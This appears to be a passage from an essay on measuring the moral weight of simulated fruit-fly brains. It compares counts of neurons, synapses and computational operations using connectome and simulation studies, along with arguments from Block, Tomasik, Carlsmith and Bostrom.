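Pugliese and colleagues offer a better comparison with another descending neuron, DNb08, which makes the legs of a headless fly wave as if searching for the ground. When they pruned for that rhythm, they were most often left with five interneurons, which again included E1 and E2 but not I1.

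### Pruning a whole nervous system

Mahdavi and colleagues then tried the same approach on a male fly's entire brain and nerve cord. Their model has 176,422 neurons, about 6% more than Ye's simulation of a male fly. They stimulated all 17,937 sensory neurons at once, recorded the response of all 815 motor neurons, and looked for a smaller network that responded similarly. A network of only these 18,752 sensory and motor neurons failed every test, but it passed after they added 93 other neurons.

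This network passed only because the test was lenient. On a scale where 0 means no loss of the original motor response, its error was 0.46, just under the test's limit of 0.5. With a limit of 0.05, the smallest network that Mahdavi and colleagues found had 113,578 neurons, or 64% of the total. Depending on the permitted error, the neurons that suffice for this one response have a weight between 0.22 and 1.3 millionths of a human's.

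| Permitted error | Neurons kept | Measured error | Weight, in millionths of a human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full network) | 176,422 | 0 | 2.05 |
| 0.05 | 113,578 | 0.007 | 1.32 |
| 0.2 | 88,435 | 0.08 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 18,845 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

The choice of neurons to delete also matters. Deleting 62,844 well-chosen neurons barely changed the response, but deleting the same number at random produced an average error of 0.73. But heavy pruning can be uninformative. In a 2,488-neuron piece of the nerve cord, the search removed every neuron outside the interface and still kept 95% of the response, because the 72 interface neurons could produce that much alone. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting how well the interface alone reproduces the response.

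They also stress that these results describe a simulator, so a set of neurons that is enough in the model may not be enough in the animal. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) reports that another team traced connections in the nerve cord and identified a five-neuron walking circuit, which shares only one neuron with the three-interneuron circuit. Nobody yet knows why the two teams found different circuits.

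### Which units stand for fly neurons

A pruned model, a network trained from scratch and a network wired from an existing connectome can all make a fly's legs move, but the "neurons" counted for a neuron-based weight are very different things in each.

| Model | Origin | Units | Fly neurons represented | Weight by units, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced walking circuit | Pruned from the fly's wiring | 148 | 148 | 0.0017 |
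| Vaxenburg's walking controller | Trained from scratch | 2,048 | None | 0.024 |
| Digital sphinx | Borrowed from the worm | 302, plus the decoder's | None | 0.0035 or more |
| FlyGM | The fly's whole connectome, with training | About 139,000, plus the encoder's and decoder's | About 139,000 | 1.6 or more |

The units of a pruned model represent fly neurons, as they do in Shiu and colleagues' model. E1, for example, represents a particular cell that a biologist could look for in a living fly and silence. The pruned model has fewer units and represents fewer neurons, so it gets the same low weight whichever we count.

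Vaxenburg's network represents no neurons, so its neuron-based weight is zero. Someone who counts neurons only as a proxy for information processing may still want to give it some weight. Counting each of its units as a neuron gives 0.024 millionths, about seven times the worm's weight. But St Jules equates one detailed cortical neuron with about 1,000 artificial ones, and at that ratio the network counts as two neurons. Fly neurons may be simpler than cortical ones, so the right ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000 artificial neurons per fly neuron.

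If the sphinx's units represent anything, they represent worm neurons. Each unit keeps its worm neuron's connections to other neurons, but it receives random combinations of fly leg angles and sends its output to a decoder that no worm has. For this reason, Brunton and colleagues consider the units' identities meaningless. A worm's weight of 0.0035 millionths is therefore generous for the 302 units, and the fly's body adds nothing to it. A count of artificial units should also include the decoder, since it did all the learning.

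### Should equal behavior earn equal weight?

The argument for judging these models by their behavior is that people mostly judge animals this way. Nobody can observe a fly's experiences directly, so most of the evidence comes from what flies do, and insects do far more than one might expect from their small neuron counts. If a simulation did everything a fly does, giving it less weight because it had fewer units could look like prejudice against an unfamiliar design. On this view, a full behavioral copy would get the same weight as the fly, 1.6 millionths, whether it had 302 units or 302 million.

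No model here comes close to that standard. The sphinx walks, and Vaxenburg's fly walks and flies. Even a living fly's walking is weak evidence about its welfare, because a headless fly can also walk, and few people would give it the same moral weight as a whole fly.

When a model is trained to imitate an animal, its behavior is even weaker evidence of an inner state. An animal guarding an injury suggests an inner state partly because nobody designed that behavior to look convincing. But a controller trained on recordings of flies moves like a fly because its training rewarded it for doing so.

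A model can make the same mistakes as a fly without sharing the fly's mechanism. Flies see motion in the wrong direction when a moving pattern swaps light for dark at every step. Dhawan (2026) found in *FlyHack* that the connectome-based vision model of Lappalainen and colleagues often makes this mistake, but so do ordinary image-processing networks trained on the same task.

Even a model that matched a fly's behavior in every possible situation might not be enough. The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic reason for this doubt in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he imagined a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Each time a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a human, but Block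 argued that it would have no intelligence of its own because it only looks up replies.

Block's argument concerns intelligence, but it also applies to welfare. A robot would flinch, groom and feed exactly like a fly if it looked up each movement in a table listing what a fly would do after every possible sequence of sensor readings. It is hard to believe that looking up the entry for "flinch" would hurt. If it wouldn't, two systems can behave identically but differ in welfare, so identical behavior alone doesn't justify giving them equal weight.

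Nobody could build the table. Even if each of the sphinx's 148 sensors had only two possible readings, a single moment would have 2^148, or about 4 × 10^44, possible combinations. A sequence of two moments would have about 10^89, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any device small enough to exist would therefore have to calculate its responses, and perhaps that calculation is what matters. But accepting that means giving up the original claim, because the weight would then depend on what happens inside the device.

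Functionalists can accept Block's example for a similar reason. They care about how a system's parts interact, and the entries in the table don't interact. The table has no state that functions as hunger, and no memory that several behaviors draw on. A functionalist can therefore hold that Chalmers's silicon brain has experiences but the table doesn't.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate a similar distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. A true emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report that it could not. A wide enough range of tests could in principle distinguish the diary model from an emulation, but not a complete lookup table.

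This reply doesn't tie weight to the number of neurons. A network with far fewer units than a fly has neurons could have states that work like hunger, fear and pain. Functionalists who think these broad roles are enough could give it the fly's full weight, while those who think the roles of single neurons matter would not. We don't have to choose between these views for the small models here, because a controller that converts "walk forward" into joint movements has no evident need for hunger, fear or pain.

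One of the eLife reviewers asked how Brunton and colleagues could have discovered that their model was useless if they had not known it from the start. Watching it walk would not have been enough. A better test is to make the same change to the model and the animal and compare the results, as Shiu and colleagues did when they switched on 106 types of cell. This test is impossible for the sphinx because a fly has no worm neurons to switch on. Minnick and colleagues take another precaution by training nothing, so whatever their fly does well owes more to the connectome and less to a clever decoder.

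### Neurons that one task can do without

One could instead treat the small models as evidence about the animal. On this view, three interneurons are enough for a walking rhythm, so 4,456 of the 4,604 neurons in the full network are unnecessary. If they contribute nothing, they should not add to the weight given to the fly, and the same reasoning might rule out counting most of the fly's brain.

The neurons that are enough for walking are not enough for everything a fly does. The pruned neurons include whichever ones adjust the speed of the rhythm to the strength of the command. Only two of the five interneurons for DNb08's searching movements survive in the walking circuit. A list of the neurons that a fly needs would have to cover feeding, grooming, courtship, learning and everything else it does, and even that list might miss neurons that affect how the fly feels without changing its behavior.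 Walking is a particularly bad choice of task because cats and cockroaches can walk without any input from the brain, so counting only the neurons necessary for walking would imply that a cat's brain has no moral weight.

Whether a neuron is necessary also depends on which other neurons are present. Silencing I1 destroys the rhythm in the reduced circuit but has no effect on it in the full network, where other inhibitory neurons take over. A rule that gives unnecessary neurons no weight would therefore count I1 in the pruned model but not in the whole fly, although I1 has the same connections to E1 and E2 in both. In the whole fly, the rule would also exclude each of I1's substitutes, even though the fly cannot walk without at least one of these neurons.

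Pruning does not always produce the same circuit. When Mahdavi and colleagues allowed an error of 0.1 instead of 0.05, they found working circuits in which one inhibitory neuron, I2, replaced another, I1. In Pugliese and colleagues' simulation of a female fly, I2 was part of the usual minimal circuit. Dhawan searched 50 trained copies of the same vision model for small groups of cell types that would preserve its motion detectors. The search succeeded in 25 of them, and the groups differed from copy to copy. If several sets of neurons are each sufficient, there is no special reason to count one set rather than another.

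Counting only the neurons a fly needs for a task, but all of a human's, would also lower the fly's weight for no good reason. Nobody knows how many neurons a human could lose and still perform a given task.

A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. There seems to be little reason to count a neuron if removing it would never change anything else in the brain, whatever the animal was doing and whichever other neurons were missing. Shriver's relay neurons come close to meeting this condition, since a direct link could replace them. The pruning studies have not shown that any fly neuron meets it, because each study tested only one or two tasks.

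The results do matter for a simulation that someone has actually pruned. If a researcher deletes 4,456 units and runs the remaining 148, the deleted units cannot add to the simulation's weight, which is then at most 0.0017 millionths. If the researcher also leaves out units that no available input can make fire, as seemed sensible for Eon Systems' fly, that excludes most of the motor neurons. About six to nine neurons would remain under typical settings, with a weight of roughly 0.0001 millionths.

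## Counting synapses instead of neurons

A neuron count gives a cell with ten partners the same weight as a cell with ten thousand. A typical neuron in the fly's brain receives strong connections from 11 other neurons and makes strong connections to 13, but Dorkenwald and colleagues found that the giant CT1 neuron receives input from 5,080 neurons and sends output to 6,399. Counting synapses would give such a cell more weight.

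### The case for synapses

The units in Shiu and colleagues' model are nearly identical apart from their wiring, so the wiring is almost all that makes it a model of a fly's brain. Minnick and colleagues tested how much the wiring matters by shuffling which neurons connect to which, while keeping each neuron's number of connections the same. Their simulated fly reached 95% of the odor sources in a set of virtual arenas with the real wiring, but only 18% with the shuffled wiring.

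A synapse count also avoids undervaluing small groups of richly connected cells. Only 27% of the neurons that lie wholly within the fly's brain are confined to the central brain, which includes the centres for learning and navigation. The central brain has about 59% of the synapses, going by Dorkenwald and colleagues' volume measurements. A simulation that left out the optic lobes would therefore lose most of its weight under a neuron count, but less than half under a synapse count.

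Counting synapses also makes some earlier problems less serious. Minnick and colleagues' fly stopped walking when the 1% of neurons with the most synapses were removed, and that removal would lower the fly's weight by more than 1%. Shriver's chain of five relay neurons would add as few as five synapses, while five ordinary fly neurons have nearly 2,000 in total.

However, the shuffling experiment is a problem for synapse counts too. The real and shuffled networks have the same number of connections, so they would get the same weight despite behaving very differently. The experiment is good evidence that the pattern of connections matters, but a total doesn't record the pattern. (Measures of integration or recurrence try to capture some of it.)

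### 50 million, 15 million or 1.5 million

Papers report about 50 million, 15 million or 1.5 million "synapses" for the same fly's brain. The largest figure is a count of physical synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues define a synapse as a pair of points, one on the sending cell and one on the receiving cell. In flies, one release site usually faces several receiving cells, and each of these pairs counts as a separate synapse.

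The project's software detected about 130 million pairs of sending and receiving ends. By publication, the project had attached 94% of the sending ends to a proofread neuron, but only 45% of the receiving ends, most of which are on fine twigs. The connectome includes a synapse only if both ends are attached to proofread neurons, which leaves 54.5 million.

The figure of 15 million comes from Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*. They ran Shiu and colleagues' model on neuromorphic chips, which have many small processors designed to work like neurons. They merged all the synapses from one neuron to another into a single connection, which reduced roughly 50 million synapses to 15 million connections, or one for every three to four synapses on average. They still call these connections synapses.

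Many analyses also drop the weakest connections because the software sometimes detects synapses that don't exist. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* reports about 95% accuracy in identifying connections when those with fewer than five synapses are ignored. With this threshold, Dorkenwald and colleagues count 2.7 million connections, and *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* counts 2.6 million among a slightly smaller set of neurons. The threshold removes more than 80% of the connections and leaves about 5,000 neurons with none. Dorkenwald and colleagues advise choosing a threshold to suit each analysis and mention that two synapses worked well for the optic lobes.

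Liew and colleagues give the lowest figure, 1,508,983 synapses for 138,639 neurons. This is far too low to be a count of physical synapses, and it matches neither the 15 million merged connections nor the 2.7 million strong ones. The explanation might be a threshold above five, or a misprint, since the figure is almost exactly a tenth of 15 million.

### The same circuit, reconstructed differently

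Even with a fixed definition, the synapse count depends on how a team reconstructed the brain. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* compares nine versions of the fly's compass circuit, taken from four animals. The versions contain 409 to 434 neurons, but 142,000 to 538,000 synapses.

Differences between animals can't explain all of this. Three of the versions contain the same 433 neurons from the same fly and count only connections with at least three synapses. They have 16,741, 18,452 and 23,340 connections, depending on which software detected the synapses and how the data were filtered.

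In Minnick and colleagues' connectome, each Kenyon cell has 36.6 outgoing synaptic links on average, far fewer than the 200 or so in an earlier whole-brain volume. They attribute the difference to synapse detection. Their connectome covers a brain and nerve cord and has more neurons than Dorkenwald and colleagues' connectome of a brain alone, but it has a third fewer synapses (35.7 million). Including the nerve cord can only add synapses, so most of this difference is probably an artefact of reconstruction too.

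About 1.4 million of the synapses in the total, or 4%, connect a neuron to itself. These are probably errors, and the connectome's makers recommend filtering them out. Minnick and colleagues left them in because they have no effect in the simulation, where the signal returns to the neuron while it is still unresponsive after its own spike. They would still raise the simulation's weight under a plain synapse count.

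For the living fly, a missed synapse is a measurement error that a better microscope or better software could correct, but the simulation lacks that synapse. If the simulation's Kenyon cells have only a fifth of the links that a fly's have, there is a case for giving it less weight than the fly.

### Twenty synapses or one number

In an essay on whether brain size matters morally, Tomasik asks whether someone who weights brains by their number of synapses should count each physical synapse or count all the synapses from one neuron to another as a single logical synapse. For living brains the answer depends mainly on what matters morally, but for a simulation it also depends on whether the simulation represents each physical synapse separately.

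Suppose 20 excitatory synapses connect two cells. In Shiu and colleagues' model, each spike that crosses them changes the receiving unit's input by

20 × (+1) × 0.275 mV = 5.5 mV

The computer needs only the product. Before scaling, the numbers that Wang and colleagues store for the whole brain run from −2,405 to 1,897, although most are between −100 and 100. The most negative presumably represents the connection of more than 2,400 synapses that Dorkenwald and colleagues found between two visual neurons. None of these numbers changes during a run, so they are closer to settings and don't count as state variables.

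This is a good reason to count the 20 synapses as one. A model with ten synapses of 0.55 mV, or a single one of 5.5 mV, would produce the same spikes. A programmer could also split each synapse into 1,000 synapses with a thousandth of the strength, which would multiply the synapse count by 1,000 without changing what the network does.

The argument for counting 20 synapses is that the animal has 20. They may lie on different branches of the receiving cell, and each can strengthen or weaken separately. Multicompartment models, unlike point neurons, can preserve the differences in location.

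For point-neuron models, counting connections seems more reasonable, with the number of physical synapses as an upper limit. But the number of connections depends on what counts as a node. Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that parts of some large fly neurons work fairly independently and perhaps should be separate nodes in the connectome. Splitting these neurons would divide the connection with more than 2,400 synapses into many smaller ones.

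Electrical synapses are hard to count under either rule. Minnick and colleagues added connections by hand to restore the escape pathway, and it is unclear whether each should count as one synapse or as the 104 or more chemical synapses it stood for.

### Does strength matter?

Tomasik points out that a connection's strength also depends on how much transmitter the sending cell releases and how many receptors the receiving cell has. Shiu and colleagues' model gives every synapse the same strength. Other models set strength separately from synapse number. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes a network with one trainable number for each connection in the fly's brain. The network learned sums such as 38 + 45. Training changes what such a network can do without changing how many connections it has.

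Tomasik also asks about relative strength. If a neuron gets one very strong input and two barely noticeable ones, it has in effect one input, whereas three equal inputs are really three. A standard formula for an effective number captures this:

effective inputs = (Σ *w*_i)² / Σ *w*_i²

Here *w*_i is the strength of input *i*. Three equal inputs count as 3 effective inputs, while inputs with strengths of 100, 1 and 1 count as 1.04. One could add up the effective inputs of every neuron and use that total instead of the number of connections.

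Minnick and colleagues have some evidence that relative strength matters. In their simulation, every tested pathway that supplied at least 2% of an identified neuron's input synapses could drive that neuron if stimulated strongly enough, while those that supplied 0.03% or less could not. But weak inputs can add up, and the formula would give almost no weight to a hundred of them that together pushed a neuron past its threshold.

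Someone who values synapses because they store what an animal has learned might care more about whether a synapse's strength can change than about how strong it is. In Minnick and colleagues' learning experiments, 8,377 of the 11.75 million connections (0.07%) could change strength. In Shiu and colleagues' model, the strength of every connection is fixed.

### The human-to-fly ratio

Wang and colleagues give an estimate of 10^15 synapses for the human brain. Dividing the fly's 54.5 million synapses by this gives the fly a weight of 0.055 millionths, about a thirtieth of the 1.6 millionths it gets when neurons are counted. By synapse count, 18 million flies would equal one human, compared with 620,000 by neuron count.

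That probably understates the fly's weight, since the human figure doesn't leave out synapses that proofreaders failed to attach. Using all 130 million detected synapses gives 0.13 millionths, or about 7.7 million flies per human. The human figure is also rough. Tomasik's essay cites an average of 7,000 synaptic connections per human neuron, which would imply about 6 × 10^14 in total and raise the fly's weight to 0.22 millionths. Depending on these choices, switching from neurons to synapses divides the fly's weight by between 7 and 30.

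| Figure for the fly | What it counts | Result of dividing by 10^15, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | All detected synapses | 0.13 |
| 54.5 million | Synapses with both ends attached to a neuron | 0.055 |
| 15 million | Connections of any strength | 0.015 |
| 2.7 million | Connections with at least five synapses | 0.0027 |
| 1.5 million | Unclear | 0.0015 |

Only the top two rows compare synapses with synapses. The next two divide the fly's connections by the human's synapses, an easy mistake when papers use "synapse" for both. Comparing connections with connections would require the number of connected pairs of neurons in the human brain, which none of these papers gives. If human neurons had the same average number of synapses per connection as fly neurons, the ratio of connections would equal the ratio of synapses.

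The fly's weight falls because human neurons have far more synapses each, about 11,600 on these figures, against 390 to 930 for the fly. In *Sentience and brain size*, Tomasik (2009) relayed a friend's remark that humans have proportionally more synapses than insects, but was unsure how to include this in a weight. The weight of *C. elegans* falls by an even larger factor, about 500, from 0.0035 millionths to 0.0000067 millionths, using Wang and colleagues' figure of roughly 6,700 synapses.

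These ratios assume that weight rises in proportion to synapses. Tomasik quotes someone who would instead choose a function that rises with synapse count but flattens out, on the grounds that making a neural network larger adds less and less to its capacity for suffering. This person thinks the curve might flatten well before the level of fish, or even insects. For illustration, suppose a brain with *S* synapses gets a weight of

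*w* = *S* / (*S* + *K*)

where *K* is the number of synapses at which the weight reaches half its maximum. If *K* is one million, the fly's weight is 98% of a human's, and the worm's is 0.7%. If *K* is 10^12, the fly gets only 55 millionths. Nobody has evidence that would fix *K*, so the shape of the function matters far more than the accuracy of the count. With *K* at one million, replacing 54.5 million by 15 million lowers the fly's weight only from 98% to 94%.

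### Links between population units

A link between two population units combines the synapses of many connections. In the earlier rate equation, the single number *J* stands for all the input each cell receives from its own pool. If a pool has 1,000 cells and each receives input from 100 of the others, *J* replaces 100,000 connections, while the unit replaces only 1,000 neurons. The choice between counting what is in the model and what it represents therefore matters even more for synapses than for neurons.

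Minnick and colleagues divide their network into 24 regions, which form 576 ordered pairs, including each region paired with itself. At least one synapse joins 358 of these pairs. A model with one unit per region would therefore have 24 units and 358 links, each standing for about 100,000 synapses on average. Relative to the 10^15 synapses in a human brain, the 358 links would have a weight of 3.6 × 10^-13, compared with 3.6 × 10^-8 for the 35.7 million synapses they represent.

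The lower figure is closer to what the model contains, because a link with a single strength cannot represent some of its synapses strengthening while others weaken. The higher figure is an upper limit, for the same reason as with neurons.

Comparing links with links would not solve the problem. A model with one unit for each of the 78 regions in Dorkenwald and colleagues' map of the fly brain could have at most 6,084 links. A model of a human brain divided into 78 regions would have the same maximum, and could easily get the same weight as the fly model.

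## Counting computation

Counting neurons or synapses is an indirect way to measure a brain's information processing. There may be no better way in a living animal, but a programmer can work out how many operations a simulation performs, so it seems natural to count those instead.

What a count of computation should include is less clear. Many of the computer's operations are housekeeping, such as moving numbers in and out of memory. The model specifies only certain updates, such as recalculating a voltage. A third quantity is the information the network transforms, which may be small even when the computer performs many operations, since most updates leave a silent unit unchanged.

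### The arithmetic of a simulated fly

The point-neuron fly of Shiu and colleagues is simple enough to estimate by hand. A computer can't follow the model's two equations continuously, so it advances them in steps of length Δ*t*, usually 0.1 milliseconds. If *v* is the voltage above its resting value, each step calculates

new *v* = *v* + (Δ*t* / *T*) · (*g* − *v*)

new *g* = *g* − (Δ*t* / τ) · *g*

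The two fractions are constants, so these lines take five additions, subtractions and multiplications. Adding new input, checking the threshold and timing the unresponsive period after a spike bring the total to about ten. For 139,000 neurons updated 10,000 times a second, the cost is

139,000 × 10,000 × 10 ≈ 14 billion operations per second

This is per second of the fly's time, so it doesn't depend on how fast the computer runs.

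Spikes add a second term to the count. Each spike requires one addition for every connection it crosses, so the number of extra additions per second is roughly the number of connections times the average firing rate. When Wang and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the whole network averaged about 0.1 spikes per neuron per second. With 15 million connections, that makes 1.5 million additions per second, or 0.01% of the total. Even if every neuron fired 40 times a second, spikes would add only about 4%. Nearly all the arithmetic goes into updating cells, most of which are inactive.

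Lengthening the step to 1 millisecond avoids much of this work, cutting the main term to 1.4 billion. Wang and colleagues tried both steps and compared each neuron's average firing rate over ten runs. The rates were broadly similar, although the team had to round both the 1.8-millisecond delay and the 2.2-millisecond unresponsive period to 2 milliseconds for the longer step. Individual spikes must have shifted slightly, but comparing averages would not show this.

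Skipping idle neurons doesn't change the spikes. If a neuron's *v* and *g* are both zero, the equations return zero, so the program can skip it until input arrives. In the sugar test, about 420 neurons (0.3%) fired. If each connects to an average of 108 others, at most about 45,000 cells receive input. Updating only the 420 would take even less computation, but there is no way to tell in advance which of the other cells will stay below threshold.

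| What the program updates | Operations per second of fly time |
|---|---|
| Every neuron, every 0.1 ms | 14 billion |
| Neurons that have received input, every 0.1 ms | Up to 4.5 billion |
| Every neuron, every 1 ms | 1.4 billion |
| Only the neurons that fire, every 0.1 ms | 0.04 billion |

### The same fly on specialised chips

Wang and colleagues ran the model on 12 neuromorphic Loihi 2 chips and compared them with a conventional simulator. The conventional simulator took 4.4 seconds to simulate one second of the fly's brain activity. The chips took 0.054 seconds with the short time step and 0.012 seconds with the long one. Their advantage depended on the neurons being mostly silent. When the team made every neuron fire 40 times a second, the chips took 5.8 seconds with the short step and the conventional simulator took 14 seconds.

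The firing rates didn't perfectly match those in the original simulation, with some neurons firing more and others less. The team had capped 1,091 of the 15 million connection strengths because the chips could not store very large ones, and had delivered the sugar signal slightly differently. When the team made the same two changes in ordinary software, the same differences appeared, so they came from the changes to the model and not from the chips.

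Ye simulated the male fly on a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. It took 87 milliseconds on average to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity. Part of this speed came from how the chip stores spikes in transit to other cells. Ye's design writes one record per spike and looks up the connections when the spike is due to arrive, whereas a simple design writes a separate record for every connection, up to 11,200 for one spike. This cut traffic to external memory by more than half without changing a single bit of the results.

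Researchers usually compare computers by how many floating-point operations they perform per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is a piece of arithmetic on numbers in a format like scientific notation. The Loihi 2 and FPGA versions update their neurons with fixed-point arithmetic, which treats numbers as scaled integers, so strictly counted, their simulated neurons use no FLOP/s. To give them the same weight as the conventional version, one would have to count all the arithmetic operations the model requires, whether or not they are floating-point.

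### Detailed cells and the human brain

Counting operations gives even more weight to detailed cells than counting compartments does. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) says that the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which has a single compartment with realistic ion channels, requires 1.2 million FLOP/s. If each of the 642 compartments in Amsalem and colleagues' cell needed that much, the whole cell would need about 770 million FLOP/s, and eighteen such cells would need as much computation as the fly's entire brain.

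| Model of one neuron | Operations per second | Number of cells that cost as much as the fly |
|---|---|---|
| Point neuron, 0.1 ms step | 100,000 | 139,000 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1.2 million | 11,600 |
| The same, 50 compartments | 60 million | 230 |
| The same, 642 compartments | 770 million | 18 |
| Network that imitates a pyramidal cell | 20 billion | Less than one |

The bottom row is the artificial network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained. Its 896 units imitate one rat neuron, but they would require more operations than a whole simulated fly. Carlsmith also gives a figure of 10^13 FLOP/s for the detailed model that this network imitates, based on how much longer the detailed model took to run. That is over 10,000 times the estimate based on the number of compartments in a similar cell. Carlsmith calls the figure very loose, and the gap suggests that running time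 is a poor guide to the number of operations.

Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough to match what the human brain can do, given the right software. This range assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and 1 to 100 operations per spike. Working out when each neuron fires might take a similar amount of computation. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

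Dividing the fly's 14 billion operations by this range gives a weight from 0.14 to 1,400 millionths of a human's. Most of that spread comes from comparing unlike things. The numerator is the number of operations used by one way of programming a fly, while the denominator is an estimate of how many would be enough to do a human brain's tasks. Carlsmith also sets aside consciousness and moral status and considers only inputs and outputs.

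Treating both brains the same way removes most of the difference, along with most of the reason for counting operations. If every human neuron were a point neuron updated at the same rate as the fly's, the human total would be 8.6 × 10^15. The fly would again have a weight of 1.6 millionths, because the number of operations per neuron cancels out. If Carlsmith's method were used for the fly instead, with the same firing rate and the same number of operations per spike, the ratio would equal the ratio of synapses. Counting operations adds information only if the two brains differ in how active their cells are or how much computation each cell does. For example, if the fly's neurons fired ten times as often as a human's, its synapse-based weight would be ten times higher.

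### Should wasteful code earn more weight?

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik asks how to compare a computer built from Lego with a nanoscale machine that performs the same operations. The Lego machine is vastly bigger, but if each controlled a robot, the two robots would behave identically. Tomasik's intuition is that the two machines should count about equally because they run the same algorithm. He suspects that most people care more about the size of the algorithm than the physical size of the machine.

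Algorithmic size has a similar problem, because one program can take far more steps than another to do the same job. Tomasik mentions two sorting algorithms, quicksort and bubblesort. To sort 1,000 items, bubblesort can need about 500,000 comparisons, while quicksort typically needs somewhere over 10,000. Tomasik finds it wrong for a mind to count more in direct proportion to the extra steps its inefficient algorithms take.

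This could easily happen with the simulated fly. Skipping updates to idle neurons removes at least two-thirds of the arithmetic and leaves the spikes exactly the same. It would be strange if this change also removed two-thirds of the fly's moral weight, and stranger still if calculating each voltage three times and discarding two of the results could restore it.

The objection also applies to living brains. Tomasik conjectures that evolution has kept bee brains efficient because they have little tissue and energy to work with, while human brains contain more of the equivalent of legacy code in software. If extra steps that achieve nothing shouldn't count, some human neurons might deserve less weight than a bee's. That supports raising neuron counts to a power below one, as Tomasik suggests elsewhere, though nobody has measured how much of a human brain is redundant.

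Some people would deny that running the same algorithm is enough. In *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, Leuenberger (2021) argues that a realistic digital emulation would be orders of magnitude less conscious than the brain it copies, and treats neuromorphic hardware as a different case. On that view, Wang and colleagues' chips might deserve more weight than the conventional simulator, even though they run the same model in a fraction of the time.

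### The least computation that would do

One could answer Tomasik by counting only the fewest operations needed to do the job. Every version of the fly would then get the same weight, however wastefully it was programmed. Finding a faster program would change our estimate of that weight but not the weight itself.

Nobody knows the least computation needed to match a brain. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough without knowing whether fewer would do. Carlsmith's range for the human brain is likewise an estimate of how much computation is enough. The researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expects the brain's methods for at least some tasks to be close to maximally efficient, and thinks those methods use most of the brain's resources. If so, what the brain does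 would be a reasonable guide to the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

The minimum also depends on what the faster program has to preserve. Ye tested this by shrinking the memory for each simulated neuron from 41 bits to 24. A readout trained to recognise handwritten digits from the fly's activity gave the same answers as before on all 10,000 images. Average firing rates changed by less than 0.25 spikes per second, but only 42% of individual spikes still matched. Someone who cares about firing rates or what the network can do could accept the smaller version as equivalent, but not someone who cares about exact spikes.

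A cruder 24-bit format suppressed 63% of the spikes and changed 987 of the 10,000 answers, yet accuracy rose slightly, from 86.9% to 87.8%. If accuracy at this task were all that mattered, most of the fly's spikes would be unnecessary. Block's lookup table would be enough if only outward behavior mattered, and it would need almost no arithmetic, though its memory would have to be impossibly large.

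Memory raises a further problem, because a program can often use less of one resource by using more of another. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of storing the fly's connections. One sent fewer messages between processors but needed 20 chips, and even then the team had to limit how many inputs a neuron could have. The other fit the whole network onto 12 chips but sent more messages. Neither computation is smaller in every respect. To define a minimum, the person assigning the weight would therefore have to specify what to preserve and how much each resource counts.

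### Counts that ignore the code

Counting spike deliveries avoids some of these difficulties. A delivery is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. The count depends on the network and its activity, so a programmer can't raise it by repeating calculations or choosing a shorter time step. In the sugar test, about 50 million synapses and an average rate of 0.1 spikes per second give roughly 5 million deliveries per second. Carlsmith's figures for the human brain imply 10^13 to 10^15 per second, so the fly would have a weight of 0.005 to 0.5 millionths.

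This seems the best available measure of processing, but like a count of active neurons, it changes from moment to moment. It also gives all spikes equal weight, including those that arrive at a cell too far below its threshold to matter.

Information theory offers a more direct measure. About 20 sugar-sensing neurons in Wang and colleagues' test received random input at 150 spikes per second. Each input therefore had a 1.5% chance of spiking in any 0.1-millisecond step. Treating the steps as independent, the standard formula gives

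−0.015 · log₂(0.015) − 0.985 · log₂(0.985) ≈ 0.11 bits per step

That comes to about 1,100 bits per second for each input, or 22,000 for all 20. Nothing else in the conventional simulation is random, so these inputs determine all the other neurons' spikes, which therefore add no information.

The amount of information entering a network is a poor guide to how much work the network does with it. Carlsmith gives the example of RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long that took the equivalent of 900 years on one processor core to factor. Random static can also contain more bits than an orderly signal, although an animal learns nothing from it. To measure the work itself, we would have to return to some count of steps and decide which steps are necessary.

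### Splitting a computer in two

Inefficient code repeats work over time, but a computer can also repeat it in space by running the same calculation on several components at once. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks when this duplication produces more experience, assuming that a computer running the right program would be conscious.

Bostrom first argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, even if the experiences feel alike. If they shared a single experience, copying a brain in severe pain would not add any pain. If the universe is infinite, every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere already, so on this view nobody could ever cause new pain. Bostrom thinks we should reject a view with that consequence.

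He then imagines turning one conscious computer into two by splitting its copper wires lengthwise:

1. Signals pass along an ordinary wire as the program runs.
2. Someone imagines a flat plane running along the middle of the wire. No current crosses it.
3. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into that plane.
4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves of the wire far apart.

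Doing the same to every memory cell and logic gate leaves two complete computers running the same program, and the number of streams of experience has gone from one to two. Imagining a plane can't have created the second stream, and the last step only separates parts that already work independently, so Bostrom concludes that the second stream begins when the insulation goes in.

At that moment, the current in each half carries on as before, but the way the halves would respond to a disturbance changes. Before step 3, if something blocked the upper half of the wire, the current would flow around it through the lower half. After step 3, each half would respond to its own inputs. A computer with thick wires therefore has only one stream of experience, even though the same copper could have been used to build two computers.

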